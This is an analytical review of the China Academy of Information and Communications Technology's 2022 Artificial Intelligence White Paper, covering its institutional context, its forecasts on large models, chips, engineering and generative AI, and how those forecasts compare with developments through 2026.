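# CAICT's 2022 Artificial Intelligence White Paper

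## What the white paper is and who wrote it

The *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) is a short survey of artificial intelligence (AI) in China and abroad, covering policy, technology, applications and governance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published it in Chinese on April 12, 2022. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, released an English translation on June 6, 2022.

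The Chinese original, CAICT's *人工智能白皮书* (2022), has four parts, with 33 pages of text and two of references. The first part, an overview, describes national AI strategies and introduces the paper's main idea. The second covers algorithms, chips, data and software tools. Applications get less space than the paper's stated scope suggests, with finance, medicine and manufacturing sharing one paragraph. The governance part is the longest, at about 14 pages, and the paper ends with a two-page outlook.

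CAICT ties that outlook to the 14th Five-Year Plan, China's national development plan for 2021 to 2025. Such plans set priorities that ministries and local governments pursue through their own programs. CAICT says this plan and the Communist Party proposals behind it call for major research projects in frontier fields such as AI, clusters of AI companies, and wider use of AI in traditional industries. CAICT describes itself as writing at the start of the plan, although more than a year had already passed, and the paper's closing pages look ahead to growth over "the next five years." The plan period is the fairest one over which to judge CAICT's expectations.

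### CAICT, its ministry and the industry alliance

CAICT began in telecommunications. On the website of the mobile industry association GSA, it says that it dates from 1957 and calls itself a specialized think tank for government and a development platform for industry. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference series from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives its former name as the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research and lists duties that few Western think tanks have. CAICT certified equipment in China's 5G trials, and its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of the national committee that writes information security standards.

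Much of CAICT's reach in AI comes through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which links private companies, state-owned enterprises, universities and government. Several ministries prompted its creation in 2017, and CAICT leads it in practice, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. CSET's study of the alliance covers hundreds of members, from large publicly traded companies to obscure startups. The study found that the state sometimes uses the AIIA to choose which companies receive subsidies.

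In 2019, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, asked the alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year, the committee covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the use of AI to detect illegal content. It held workshops with academics and platform companies, drafted a voluntary pledge for the companies, and wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems. By 2020 the alliance was offering an official evaluation and certificate, based on those requirements, for news recommendation systems. Sheehan treats this activity as groundwork for the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media that the CAC issued over the next two years.

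So CAICT can try out a requirement as a voluntary certificate before any regulator makes it law, and it already works with a regulator outside its own ministry. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reviewed open sources for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* and thinks that leading the alliance likely gives CAICT a high degree of influence over the Chinese AI industry.

The arrangement also gives CAICT a stake in what it writes about. Because CAICT tests and certifies AI systems, it gains work and standing when customers and officials see testing as necessary, and the 2022 paper names trustworthiness as one of three directions for the field. CAICT shares this emphasis with American and European institutions, whose core principles for trustworthy AI closely resemble its own, as Sheehan noted in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022). But Sheehan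 also warned that CAICT's certificates could either speed up progress on making algorithms interpretable or turn into "bureaucratic rent seeking," depending on their technical rigor.

### How official the paper is

Analysts have good reasons to read CAICT's papers for signs of government thinking. DigiChina says CAICT's white papers show how both CAICT and MIIT see a technology, and are part of MIIT's effort to claim a role among competing agencies. Sheehan reports that observers often take CAICT to represent MIIT's views. In a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Sheehan calls CAICT "particularly influential" among the think tanks that debate AI governance, and adds that its staff have worked closely with the CAC. MIIT's institutes also dominate this kind of writing, at least among the papers that reach English readers. Of the seven translations of Chinese white papers on the AI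 industry that CSET (2023) listed as its most noteworthy, three were of papers from CAICT and three were of papers from another MIIT think tank, the China Electronics Standardization Institute.

Companies do not have to comply with the white paper, and ministries do not have to act on it. In the preface, CAICT admits that its understanding of AI needs to deepen and welcomes "criticisms and corrections." MIIT's position was less settled than CAICT's. In January 2022, three months before the paper was published, Sheehan observed that the ministry's leadership had not yet issued a policy document on trustworthy AI, and suggested watching for one as a sign of how much momentum CAICT's approach had.

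MIIT also had rivals. At the time, the CAC was writing rules for online algorithms, while the Ministry of Science and Technology promoted ethical principles and review committees inside companies. CAICT specialized in tests and certificates. Sheehan judged that the CAC had the clear upper hand, though it would probably need CAICT's tools to establish whether a company's algorithm was explainable. This ranking had changed little by 2026. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the CAC as the regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission as the coordinator of policy across ministries, and MIIT as a provider of "tech support," much of it through CAICT and other subordinate bodies. Much of this assessment rests on the work of one analyst, Sheehan, who cautions that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to follow. DigiChina's older profile, however,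 is consistent with it.

How official the paper is therefore depends on the passage. When CAICT opens by quoting Xi Jinping on merging AI with industry, or restates the goals of the five-year plan, it relays settled policy. The three-dimension scheme and the proposal for sorting AI systems by type and level of risk are CAICT's own analysis. Those passages are good evidence of what technical experts close to MIIT were thinking. They are much weaker evidence of what the government intended to do because, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, think-tank debate gives officials material to work with but does not settle policy.

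### A "new stage" with three dimensions

The paper's thesis is that AI "has gradually entered a new stage." CAICT expects technological innovation, engineering practice, and trustworthiness and safety to define and guide what comes next, and it pictures them as the three axes of a coordinate system.

Technological innovation means new algorithms and more computing power. One of CAICT's examples is AlphaFold2, the DeepMind program that won an international protein-structure prediction contest in 2020 with accuracy comparable to laboratory methods.

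Engineering practice is the ability to build, deploy and maintain AI systems by repeatable methods. It includes techniques such as MLOps, a standard process that connects the people who build a model with the business staff who need it and the operations staff who keep it running. The alternative is to treat every customer as a separate project, which CAICT compares to a small workshop and says is disappearing.

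Trustworthiness and safety concern whether people can rely on a system once it is in use. CAICT cites research in which an attacker sticks a specially designed pattern on a stop sign, causing a self-driving system to read it as a speed limit. A vision model that scores well on ordinary images and runs efficiently can still fail in this way. CAICT also puts explainability, privacy and fairness under this heading.

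The three dimensions support one another. According to CAICT, advances in algorithms and computing led to better tools, which made AI practical to use. Wide use then exposed risks, which raised demand for systems that people could trust. CAICT also acknowledges that developers had been working on all three dimensions for years. Open-source frameworks such as TensorFlow had already made models much easier to build and deploy, and the G20 had endorsed trustworthy AI in 2019. But by 2022, in CAICT's account, engineering and trustworthiness had become higher priorities.

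The "new stage" is therefore a claim about emphasis. It is hard to test because almost any development in AI fits somewhere on three axes this broad, and CAICT offers no measure of how far the field has moved along any of them. CAICT makes a more specific claim when it says that engineering capability has become "the key factor" in spreading AI across industries on a large scale. This could prove wrong, for example if more general models removed much of the need to adapt AI to each customer.

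The Chinese name of the third dimension is 可信安全 (*kexin anquan*), which CSET translates as "trustworthiness and safety." But *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as the Carnegie Endowment paper notes in discussing the "algorithm security self-assessment" that Chinese regulators require. CAICT uses the word in both senses, to cover attacks that poison a model's training data, flaws in the hardware and operating system underneath a model, and the protection of AI systems that bear on national security, the economy and social stability. The term is therefore much broader than "AI safety" is for English-speaking readers who associate that phrase mainly with accidents or loss of human control over advanced systems, and in 2022 CAICT emphasized other concerns.

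### How CAICT forecasts

The paper has no section on method. CAICT usually describes a trend and assumes it will continue. For instance, it notes that pre-trained models (models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) have been growing rapidly, and concludes that developers will keep making them larger in the near term. Most of its evidence consists of government documents and company announcements.

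CAICT takes its forecasts from outside firms. It cites an estimate by the market research company IDC that the world will hold 163 zettabytes of data in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), 80 to 90 percent of it unstructured. It also cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that AI in Chinese manufacturing will grow by more than 40 percent a year for five years. Part of its evidence that AI engineering matters is that Gartner, another research firm, had named it a top strategic technology trend two years running, which is more a sign of interest among consultants and their clients than of results. CAICT gives the title of the IDC report but no reference for the Deloitte or Gartner material, and it does not explain how any of the firms reached their conclusions.

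Elsewhere the sourcing is uneven. Academic papers support several technical passages, but some incidents in the governance part are sourced to online news stories, including one in the *Daily Mail* about an Amazon smart speaker that urged a user to commit suicide. Three of the 16 works in the reference list are CAICT's own. Much of the third dimension is based on one of them, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with a research arm of the e-commerce company JD.

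CAICT gives no probabilities for its expectations and describes no alternative scenarios, such as a shortage of advanced chips or a slowdown in the growth of models. The outlook also mixes prediction with hope. CAICT "believes" that innovation will speed up and that the industry will keep expanding during the plan period, and it "looks forward to" AI developing in a vigorous and healthy way. It foresees a batch of promising companies and industrial clusters but does not say how many or how large. Because CAICT sets so few thresholds, later events can confirm or contradict the direction of a forecast but can seldom show that CAICT was wrong about the amount.

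The paper came out in April 2022 but describes the world of late 2021. The latest events it mentions are from November 2021, when China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect and UNESCO issued its recommendation on the ethics of AI. Some figures stop earlier, such as CAICT's count of AI medical devices with Chinese regulatory approval, which ends in August 2021. The paper's survey of AI governance does not mention China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which Sheehan counts among the world's first major binding regulations on the technology. Those rules received their final signatures on December 31, 2021 and took effect on March 1, 2022, six weeks before the paper was published. MIIT, the ministry CAICT serves as a think tank, was one of the four agencies that signed them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven and a half months after the paper came out and a year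 after its information ends.

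## What it expected of AI technology and engineering

CAICT expected developers to keep making pre-trained models larger and to train them on more languages and types of data. It called the move to more varied data a useful exploration of the route to general-purpose AI. The first pre-trained models learned from text alone, later ones from text and images, and by 2021 some also handled speech. Chinese developers released at least 26 large models between 2020 and 2022, according to GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs*.

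CAICT was right about the direction of AI technology. The leading AI products of 2026 are general models that work with text, images and often speech, and companies use the same model for many kinds of work. CAICT was much less reliable on how fast the models were growing.

### The 300-fold claim

CAICT states that the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) in pre-trained models and the amount of training data were both growing 300-fold a year. The only evidence it gives is its own chart.

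GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. One year of 300-fold growth would bring the count to 52.5 trillion. A second year at that rate would bring it to about 16 quadrillion, or 90,000 times the size of GPT-3.

Actual growth was far slower, even on a favorable comparison. Alibaba's M6-10T (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, which came out about 17 months earlier. That is roughly 17-fold growth per year.

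This comparison also makes M6-10T look more impressive than it should, because the two models use their parameters differently. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process each piece of text. M6-10T is sparse. Each of its 48 layers contains 10,240 small networks called experts, and a gating network sends each word or word fragment to only some of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. Alibaba also saved time by first training the model with one set of parameter values shared by all the layers, then giving each layer its own copy and training further. Training took about 10 days in total on 512 Nvidia processors, whereas Lin and colleagues said GPT-3's took months on 10,000. They showed that M6-10T predicted text well, but did not establish whether its size would help on practical tasks.

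WuDao, another Chinese model with a very high parameter count, was also sparse. Its 1.75-trillion-parameter version used 480 experts, according to *GLM-130B*, a project page from Tsinghua KEG, a Tsinghua University group that worked on WuDao. When the group set out in December 2021 to build a highly accurate model in Chinese and English, it chose 130 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many.

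Training data also grew by far less than 300-fold a year. GPT-3's main source was 570 gigabytes of filtered web text. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, published 14 months later, used a corpus of four terabytes, about seven times as much.

Growth in computing power also shows that the 300-fold figure is far too high as a general trend. The computation needed to train a dense model is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so if both grew 300-fold a year, training computation would have to grow about 90,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year. Sparse models need less computation for their size, but the difference is far too small to close that gap.

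Parameter counts were also becoming a poor guide to quality. A week before the white paper came out, the newsletter Import AI (2022) reported that DeepMind's Chinchilla had dramatically beaten larger language models, including the company's own Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), and Gopher on 300 billion. CAICT was right that developers would want more data, but it had treated model size and data as rising together. Chinchilla showed that a smaller model trained on more data could be the better choice.

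### ERNIE and WenLan

CAICT cites a benchmark result for each of two Chinese systems to show what large models could do. The first is ERNIE 3.0, which CAICT says scored above 90 percent on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0*, reported the score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The model's English version scored 90.6 percent, against 89.8 percent for humans, and ranked first on July 3, 2021.

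CAICT's mistake made Baidu's achievement look smaller than it was. Hernandez and Brown (2020) noted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that models reached human level on GLUE in only nine months, so a score of 90 percent on that test would have been unremarkable by 2021. ERNIE 3.0 is also an odd example of the benefits of size, since it had 10 billion parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as GPT-3.

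The second system, WenLan, is a model for matching images with text. CAICT says it improved on OpenAI's CLIP by 37.0 percent. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do not give that number in *WenLan*, but it is close to the average gap in their results. They measured how often each model ranked the correct caption for an image, or the correct image for a caption, first, in the top five or in the top ten. Across these six measures, WenLan averaged about 51 percent and CLIP about 14 percent. That is a lead of about 37 percentage points, a much larger relative gain than 37 percent.

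The test favored WenLan, however. Its 11,000 test pairs came from the same collection of Chinese web material as WenLan's training data. Huo and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the captions for CLIP, which they could not retrain on Chinese data because OpenAI had not released the training code. On a separate public dataset of Chinese captions, again translated for CLIP, WenLan's average lead was about 10 points. That is probably a better estimate of its advantage on Chinese material, although translation may still have lowered CLIP's scores.

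### Computing power, chips and smaller models

CAICT says that, according to OpenAI's data, models' demand for computation had outgrown AI hardware by a factor of ten thousand. It cites Hernandez and Brown, who instead measured how much computation developers needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. They found that this amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

The gap probably comes from an earlier post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, while doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. The ratio is about 43,000. CAICT's figure is therefore defensible as an order of magnitude, but its estimate of hardware progress rests on Moore's law, a rule of thumb, and not on measurements of AI chips. Developers had made up the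 difference largely by spending more and running many chips in parallel.

In *AI and Compute*, a CSET brief published three months before the white paper, Lohn and Musser (2022) concluded that the growth in training compute OpenAI had described could not continue for long. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months implies more than elevenfold growth a year, about twice the rate Epoch AI now reports.

CAICT expected this demand to produce better training chips and more specialized chips for running finished models. For training, it names Moore Threads, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren, three Chinese startups working on graphics processors (GPUs). It also lists three specialized processors, Cambricon's MLU370, Enflame's Suisi 2.0 and Baidu's Kunlun 2, and says each had at least three to four times the computing power of its predecessor. It does not compare any of them with Nvidia's products, which Alibaba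 used for M6-10T and the WenLan team for its model.

The list omits Huawei's Ascend processors, although CAICT names Pangu as an example of a large model. Sun and colleagues report that a 200-billion-parameter version of Pangu was trained on 2,048 Ascend chips. That made Ascend more relevant to CAICT's forecast for large models than chips from a startup with no such result, particularly once US export controls restricted access to Nvidia's best chips.

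CAICT described brain-inspired chips, quantum computing and in-memory computing (doing calculations where the data is stored) as promising in theory but immature. This caution was sensible, since developers in 2026 still train leading models on GPUs and similar processors.

CAICT's forecast of smaller models that need less computation has held up well. It describes three methods: designing compact networks, pruning parts of a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower numerical precision. Its examples include a 2.8-megabyte text-recognition model from Baidu and ShuffleNet, a compact image model from the Chinese company Megvii. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom, with one-eighteenth of the computation per use. CAICT cites their paper as evidence of a hardware gap, but it is better evidence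 for this forecast. Chinchilla brought a similar benefit to language models, since a smaller model takes less computation to adapt and run.

### Knowledge, data and science

CAICT also had hopes for "knowledge computing," the attempt to give AI systems explicit facts, rules and relationships in addition to patterns learned from data. It expected that building such knowledge into deep learning would help systems reason with incomplete information and make them more efficient and easier to explain.

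ERNIE 3.0 shows how this could work. Baidu took facts from a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as who wrote a book, and paired each with an encyclopedia sentence about the same two things. It then hid either the relationship or some words of the sentence, and trained the model to fill the gap from what remained. But the knowledge graph supplied less than 1 percent of the training tokens. The SuperGLUE result cannot show how much the graph contributed, because Baidu also used a new architecture and a large body of ordinary text.

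This expectation was only partly correct. General models get most of their knowledge from ordinary training data, without a hand-built map of facts inside the network. But developers often connect them to search engines or company databases, so models still use explicit knowledge when answering. The explainable networks that CAICT hoped for have not become the standard design.

CAICT observed that deep learning needed large amounts of labeled data, and expected suppliers to offer more customized collections, such as recordings of dialects for speech recognition. It also expected more "knowledge sets," such as one on clothing design that Alibaba built with the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Specialist data remains valuable, but the large models central to CAICT's forecast learn mainly from unlabeled material, by predicting missing or next words. CAICT did not consider how far this would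 reduce the need for labels.

AI for science was one of the white paper's best predictions. CAICT expected AI methods to spread through chemistry, materials science, biology and engineering. It cites AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, and a joint Chinese and American team that won the 2020 Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. The team used AI to simulate the motion of molecules while keeping the accuracy of calculations from basic physics. By CAICT's account, the team's simulations were 100 times larger than earlier ones and ran 1,000 times faster. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold2.

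### Generative AI before ChatGPT

CAICT devoted one paragraph to generative AI. It said the technology was maturing and would combine listening, speaking, reading and writing, which fairly describes the voice assistants that companies now build on general models. It also mentioned code generation, but its main example was the digital news presenter, which turns a script or recording into video. Chinese state media had already used such presenters to cover major political meetings.

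In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, CAICT returned to the subject at length in its *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*. The paper concentrates on media, e-commerce, film and entertainment. It describes virtual hosts that sell cosmetics on livestreams after midnight, when the human hosts are off the air, and software that builds three-dimensional models of products from photographs. Education, finance, healthcare and manufacturing share a single paragraph. The paper mentions GPT-3 as the tool that students at Chapman University in California used to write a screenplay for a short film.

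In the later paper, CAICT was pessimistic about generated text, writing that companies often just filled in templates and that the results were repetitive and lacked feeling. This was a reasonable criticism of many products on sale, including the automated news writers it listed, but a poor guide to what would come next, because GPT-3 had already shown that one model could attempt new tasks from a few examples or none. ChatGPT put that ability into a conversation, and people used it to write, program, study and look things up. CAICT had foreseen more generated content, but not a general assistant that people would use for so many kinds of work.

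### The engineering argument

CAICT argued for engineering because a model that works in a laboratory is of little use to a bank or factory unless someone connects it to the organization's data, fits it to the available equipment and keeps it working. It wanted repeatable methods to replace the one-off, workshop-style approach to these tasks.

The process starts with the toolchain, the software that developers use to prepare data, then build, release and monitor models. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, or their Chinese counterparts PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, are at its core and spare developers from writing separate code for each type of hardware. CAICT's *White Paper on AI Framework Development* (2022), published two months before the AI white paper, compares frameworks to operating systems and treats them as basic infrastructure.

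MLOps gives teams a standard routine for using these tools, so they can deliver updates continuously. As a company deploys more models, it also needs model management, which means keeping records of each model's versions, performance and associated data. Without these records, staff may not know which version is running or what has changed since the model last worked well.

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, reduces the expert labor needed to build a model. It can clean data, choose which of its features a model should use, or search for a suitable network design and settings. CAICT thought this could ease the shortage of skilled staff, but acknowledged that AutoML still worked only for some steps, or for particular fields such as speech recognition and object detection.

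The last step is to run models on many kinds of equipment, from cloud servers to cameras and phones. Developers have to compress a model to fit a small device, translate it for that device's chip and then maintain it remotely. CAICT expected common platforms to handle much of this work.

CAICT offered little direct evidence for its claim that Chinese companies were struggling. It mentioned high barriers to development, scarce talent and devices that are hard to support, but gave no survey of companies or count of failed projects. Chinese research teams described some of the same difficulties. Huo and colleagues wrote that pre-trained models were typically too large for real-world applications, and Sun and colleagues wrote that limited time and hardware made such models hard to put into use. CAICT added in its September paper that many small companies were releasing generative AI products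 before they could manage the technology properly. These accounts make it plausible that companies were struggling, but they do not show that engineering was a bigger obstacle than, for example, weak models or a lack of demand.

The same research teams were working on a different solution. Baidu designed ERNIE 3.0 so that developers could leave its large shared network unchanged and retrain only a small part for each task. The WenLan team proposed offering its model through the cloud, so that other programs could send it images and text without running it themselves. General models later made this approach common. A company that once needed separate models to sort complaints, summarize reports and answer questions can now often use one model for all three, with different instructions for each.

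CAICT mentioned the convergence of pre-trained models and AutoML only briefly, as one aspect of better tooling. General models then removed the need for much of the model-building that its engineering program was meant to make more efficient. Companies still have to do work closer to the later steps in CAICT's process, such as connecting a model to their data, testing it on their own tasks, controlling its costs and noticing when an update makes it worse. Engineering has stayed important, but better models did more to bring AI into general use than CAICT expected.

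## International competition and China's industrial growth

CAICT opens its white paper by surveying other governments' AI efforts. It counts more than 40 countries and regions that had made AI a national strategy since 2016, and says the pandemic had convinced more of them that AI mattered to their competitiveness. The count depends on what qualifies as a strategy. Five months later, Liu (2022) put the number at more than 30 in *我国人工智能产业竞争力评估*, an assessment of China's AI industry for the Bank of China's research institute.

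### What governments were spending

CAICT cites European Union budgets of €95.5 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, and €7.59 billion for the Digital Europe program. Neither program is solely for AI, and CAICT does not estimate AI's share of the money.

The American figure is narrower because it excludes defense. CAICT says that US nondefense spending on AI rose by about 30 percent in 2021, to $1.5 billion. For the military, Liu lists $459 million for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a proposed $290 million for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which together equal about half the nondefense total.

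CAICT expected the United States to invest $100 billion in several fields, including AI, under the Innovation and Competition Act. The Senate passed that bill in June 2021, but it never became law. President Biden signed a successor, the CHIPS and Science Act, in August 2022. It provided about $52 billion for semiconductors. It also authorized research spending, but Congress still had to approve most of that money each year.

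Britain invested more than £2.3 billion in AI between 2014 and 2021, according to CAICT, and published a ten-year strategy in September 2021. CAICT gives no investment figure for Japan but describes a 2021 strategy that emphasized shared data platforms and help for smaller companies.

These sums cannot show who was ahead. The American figure covers a single year, the British one covers eight past years, and the European ones are multi-year budgets for much more than AI. CAICT gives no figure for China's public spending.

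For China, the white paper lists places where the government supports AI. It says MIIT backed a second batch of areas for applying AI, in Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. CAICT dates this to April 2021, but the ministry had announced it in February, as Mo (2021) reported in *AI innovation areas slated for construction*. CAICT also says that the Ministry of Science and Technology had approved 15 pilot zones, where local governments try out AI policies and technologies. However, a vice-minister had given the total as 17 in early December 2021, four months before the white paper was published, according to *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021) by Xinhua, the state news agency.

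### China's standing in 2022

CAICT treats the United States as the leader and describes American policy as an effort to keep that position. It says that China's AI technology and industry have made great progress, but gives no ranking and does not measure the gap between the two countries.

Liu's assessment is much more specific, even though it came from a Chinese state institution. It divides the industry into a foundation layer (chips, sensors, data and cloud computing), a technology layer (algorithms, software frameworks and techniques such as computer vision) and an application layer.

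China was weakest in the foundation layer. Nvidia held about 80 percent of the world market for discrete graphics processors. Chinese producers were at least two to three generations behind in FPGAs, chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. China also imported 90 percent of its sensor chips and had only about a quarter as many very large data centers as the United States. It was stronger in data, generating 23 percent of the world's total compared with 21 percent for the United States, and in chips designed for a single type of task, where Liu considered the gap small.

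China's position in the technology layer was mixed. Chinese applicants filed 78.7 percent of the world's machine vision patent applications, although the number of applications is a weak measure of their quality. In machine learning research, China ranked fourth by number of leading scholars, and none of the top five institutions was Chinese.

Liu found China strongest in applications. In one survey, 85 percent of Chinese managers supported adopting AI, compared with 43 percent of American managers. Liu cites industry estimates that imply annual growth of about 40 percent in Chinese AI applications from 2018 to 2022, but only about 21 percent in the foundation layer. Liu warned that demand and data could make the industry large in the short run, but that basic research would determine its long-run success. Liu's account of China's position is more useful than CAICT's because it identifies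 where the country depended on foreign suppliers.

### The US chip controls

That dependence soon became a bigger problem. On October 7, 2022, less than three weeks after Liu's assessment and six months after the white paper, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading processors for training large models. They also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by designing a powerful chip and having it made in Taiwan. Separate provisions limited sales of equipment for making advanced chips in China.

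The white paper presents China's new chip companies as evidence of progress but does not discuss who would manufacture their designs. CAICT did not foresee that US restrictions would affect these companies, although it had reason to consider the risk. Restrictions had already cut Huawei off from its main Taiwanese chipmaker in 2020. In October 2023, the United States put two of the companies the white paper names, Biren and Moore Threads, on a trade blacklist.

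China's leaders were already stressing self-reliance. At the Communist Party congress that opened nine days after the US announcement, Xi Jinping devoted a section of the main report to technology and talent, as The Diplomat's *What the 20th Party Congress Report Tells Us About China's AI Ambitions* (2022) noted. The timing suggests that the controls added urgency to an existing policy.

The effect of the controls is disputed. A chip researcher quoted anonymously in Global Times' *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023) said they had hindered Chinese technology but also forced China to develop its own faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls. It estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least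 2028.

### Models and computing power in late 2026

For much of 2026, Chinese models appeared to be catching up. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put their performance 6 percent below American models', after an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting a gap of about 3 percent.

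Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth with 55 points on an older version of the index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reported on December 6 that the model scored 47 points and ranked 12th on the new, harder version. It was still the best Chinese model, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points.

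The new index has more software engineering, scientific work and difficult reasoning, and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Kimi's fall therefore does not mean the model got worse, or that the whole gap opened in a few weeks. Qi, who works in the AI industry, thinks the change exposed weaknesses earlier tests had missed. That is plausible, since companies increasingly want models that can carry out long tasks on their own. Qi also points to American efforts to prevent distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and to the growing use of AI to improve AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

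The difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center by that measure. Horinger's Ascend chips provide as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s and use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

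Horinger has 18 percent of the American site's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, or about 40 percent as much computing per megawatt. Abundant electricity cannot fully make up for less efficient chips. These figures are estimates based partly on satellite images and a model of cooling equipment, and comparing two sites does not show how the two countries compare overall.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. China's best models are far closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chip supply.

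### The growth forecast and the 2017 targets

CAICT put no number on the growth it expected in China's AI industry by 2025, and the Deloitte forecast it borrowed covered only manufacturing.

Government targets provide a firmer test of the industry's growth. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for the "core" AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. This core consists of companies that supply AI hardware, software and services. The plan set larger, separate targets for related industries, including 5 trillion yuan by 2025.

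The first target required a tenfold increase from an estimated 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, according to Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). The core industry had already reached the 2025 target by the time of the white paper. In June 2022, MIIT's minister said it had passed 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion), according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022).

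Later announcements put the industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022 (Xinhua, *Burgeoning AI industry adds new impetus to Chinese economy*, 2023) and 578.4 billion in 2023 (Yan, *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*, 2024). In March 2026, MIIT minister Li Lecheng said the industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target.

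CAICT later estimated that China's AI industry grew 40 percent in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct*, 2026). This estimate can be used to calculate the figure for the missing year.

| Year | Core AI industry, billion yuan | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 430 | – | Implied by 2022 growth |
| 2022 | 508 | 18% | Xinhua |
| 2023 | 578.4 | 13.9% | Yan |
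| 2024 | about 857 | about 48% | Implied by 2025 growth |
| 2025 | over 1,200 | 40% | Xinhua |

The industry would have had to grow by 48 percent in 2024, after growing 13.9 percent the year before. Demand for generative AI could explain some of that acceleration, as could a change in what the statisticians counted.

### What the figures measure

Chinese sources describe the numbers inconsistently. Xinhua called the 508 billion yuan for 2022 "added value," while People's Daily Online's *China makes progress in AI industry* (2023) called it the value of the core sectors. The Global Times headline described a figure of more than 500 billion yuan as revenue, although the official quoted in the article spoke of industry "scale."

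An industry's total revenue and total added value can differ greatly. Suppose a company makes a chip from scratch and sells it for 100 yuan to a second company, which puts it in a server and sells the server for 150 yuan. Their combined revenue is 250 yuan because the chip's price is counted twice, while their combined added value is 150 yuan.

Estimates of the industry's size also depend on how it is defined. In the same article, Global Times cites a forecast by the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT institute, that the core industry would grow 24.8 percent a year and pass 600 billion yuan in 2026. That implies about 247 billion in 2022, roughly half of CAICT's figure of 508 billion, so the two institutes were evidently measuring different things.

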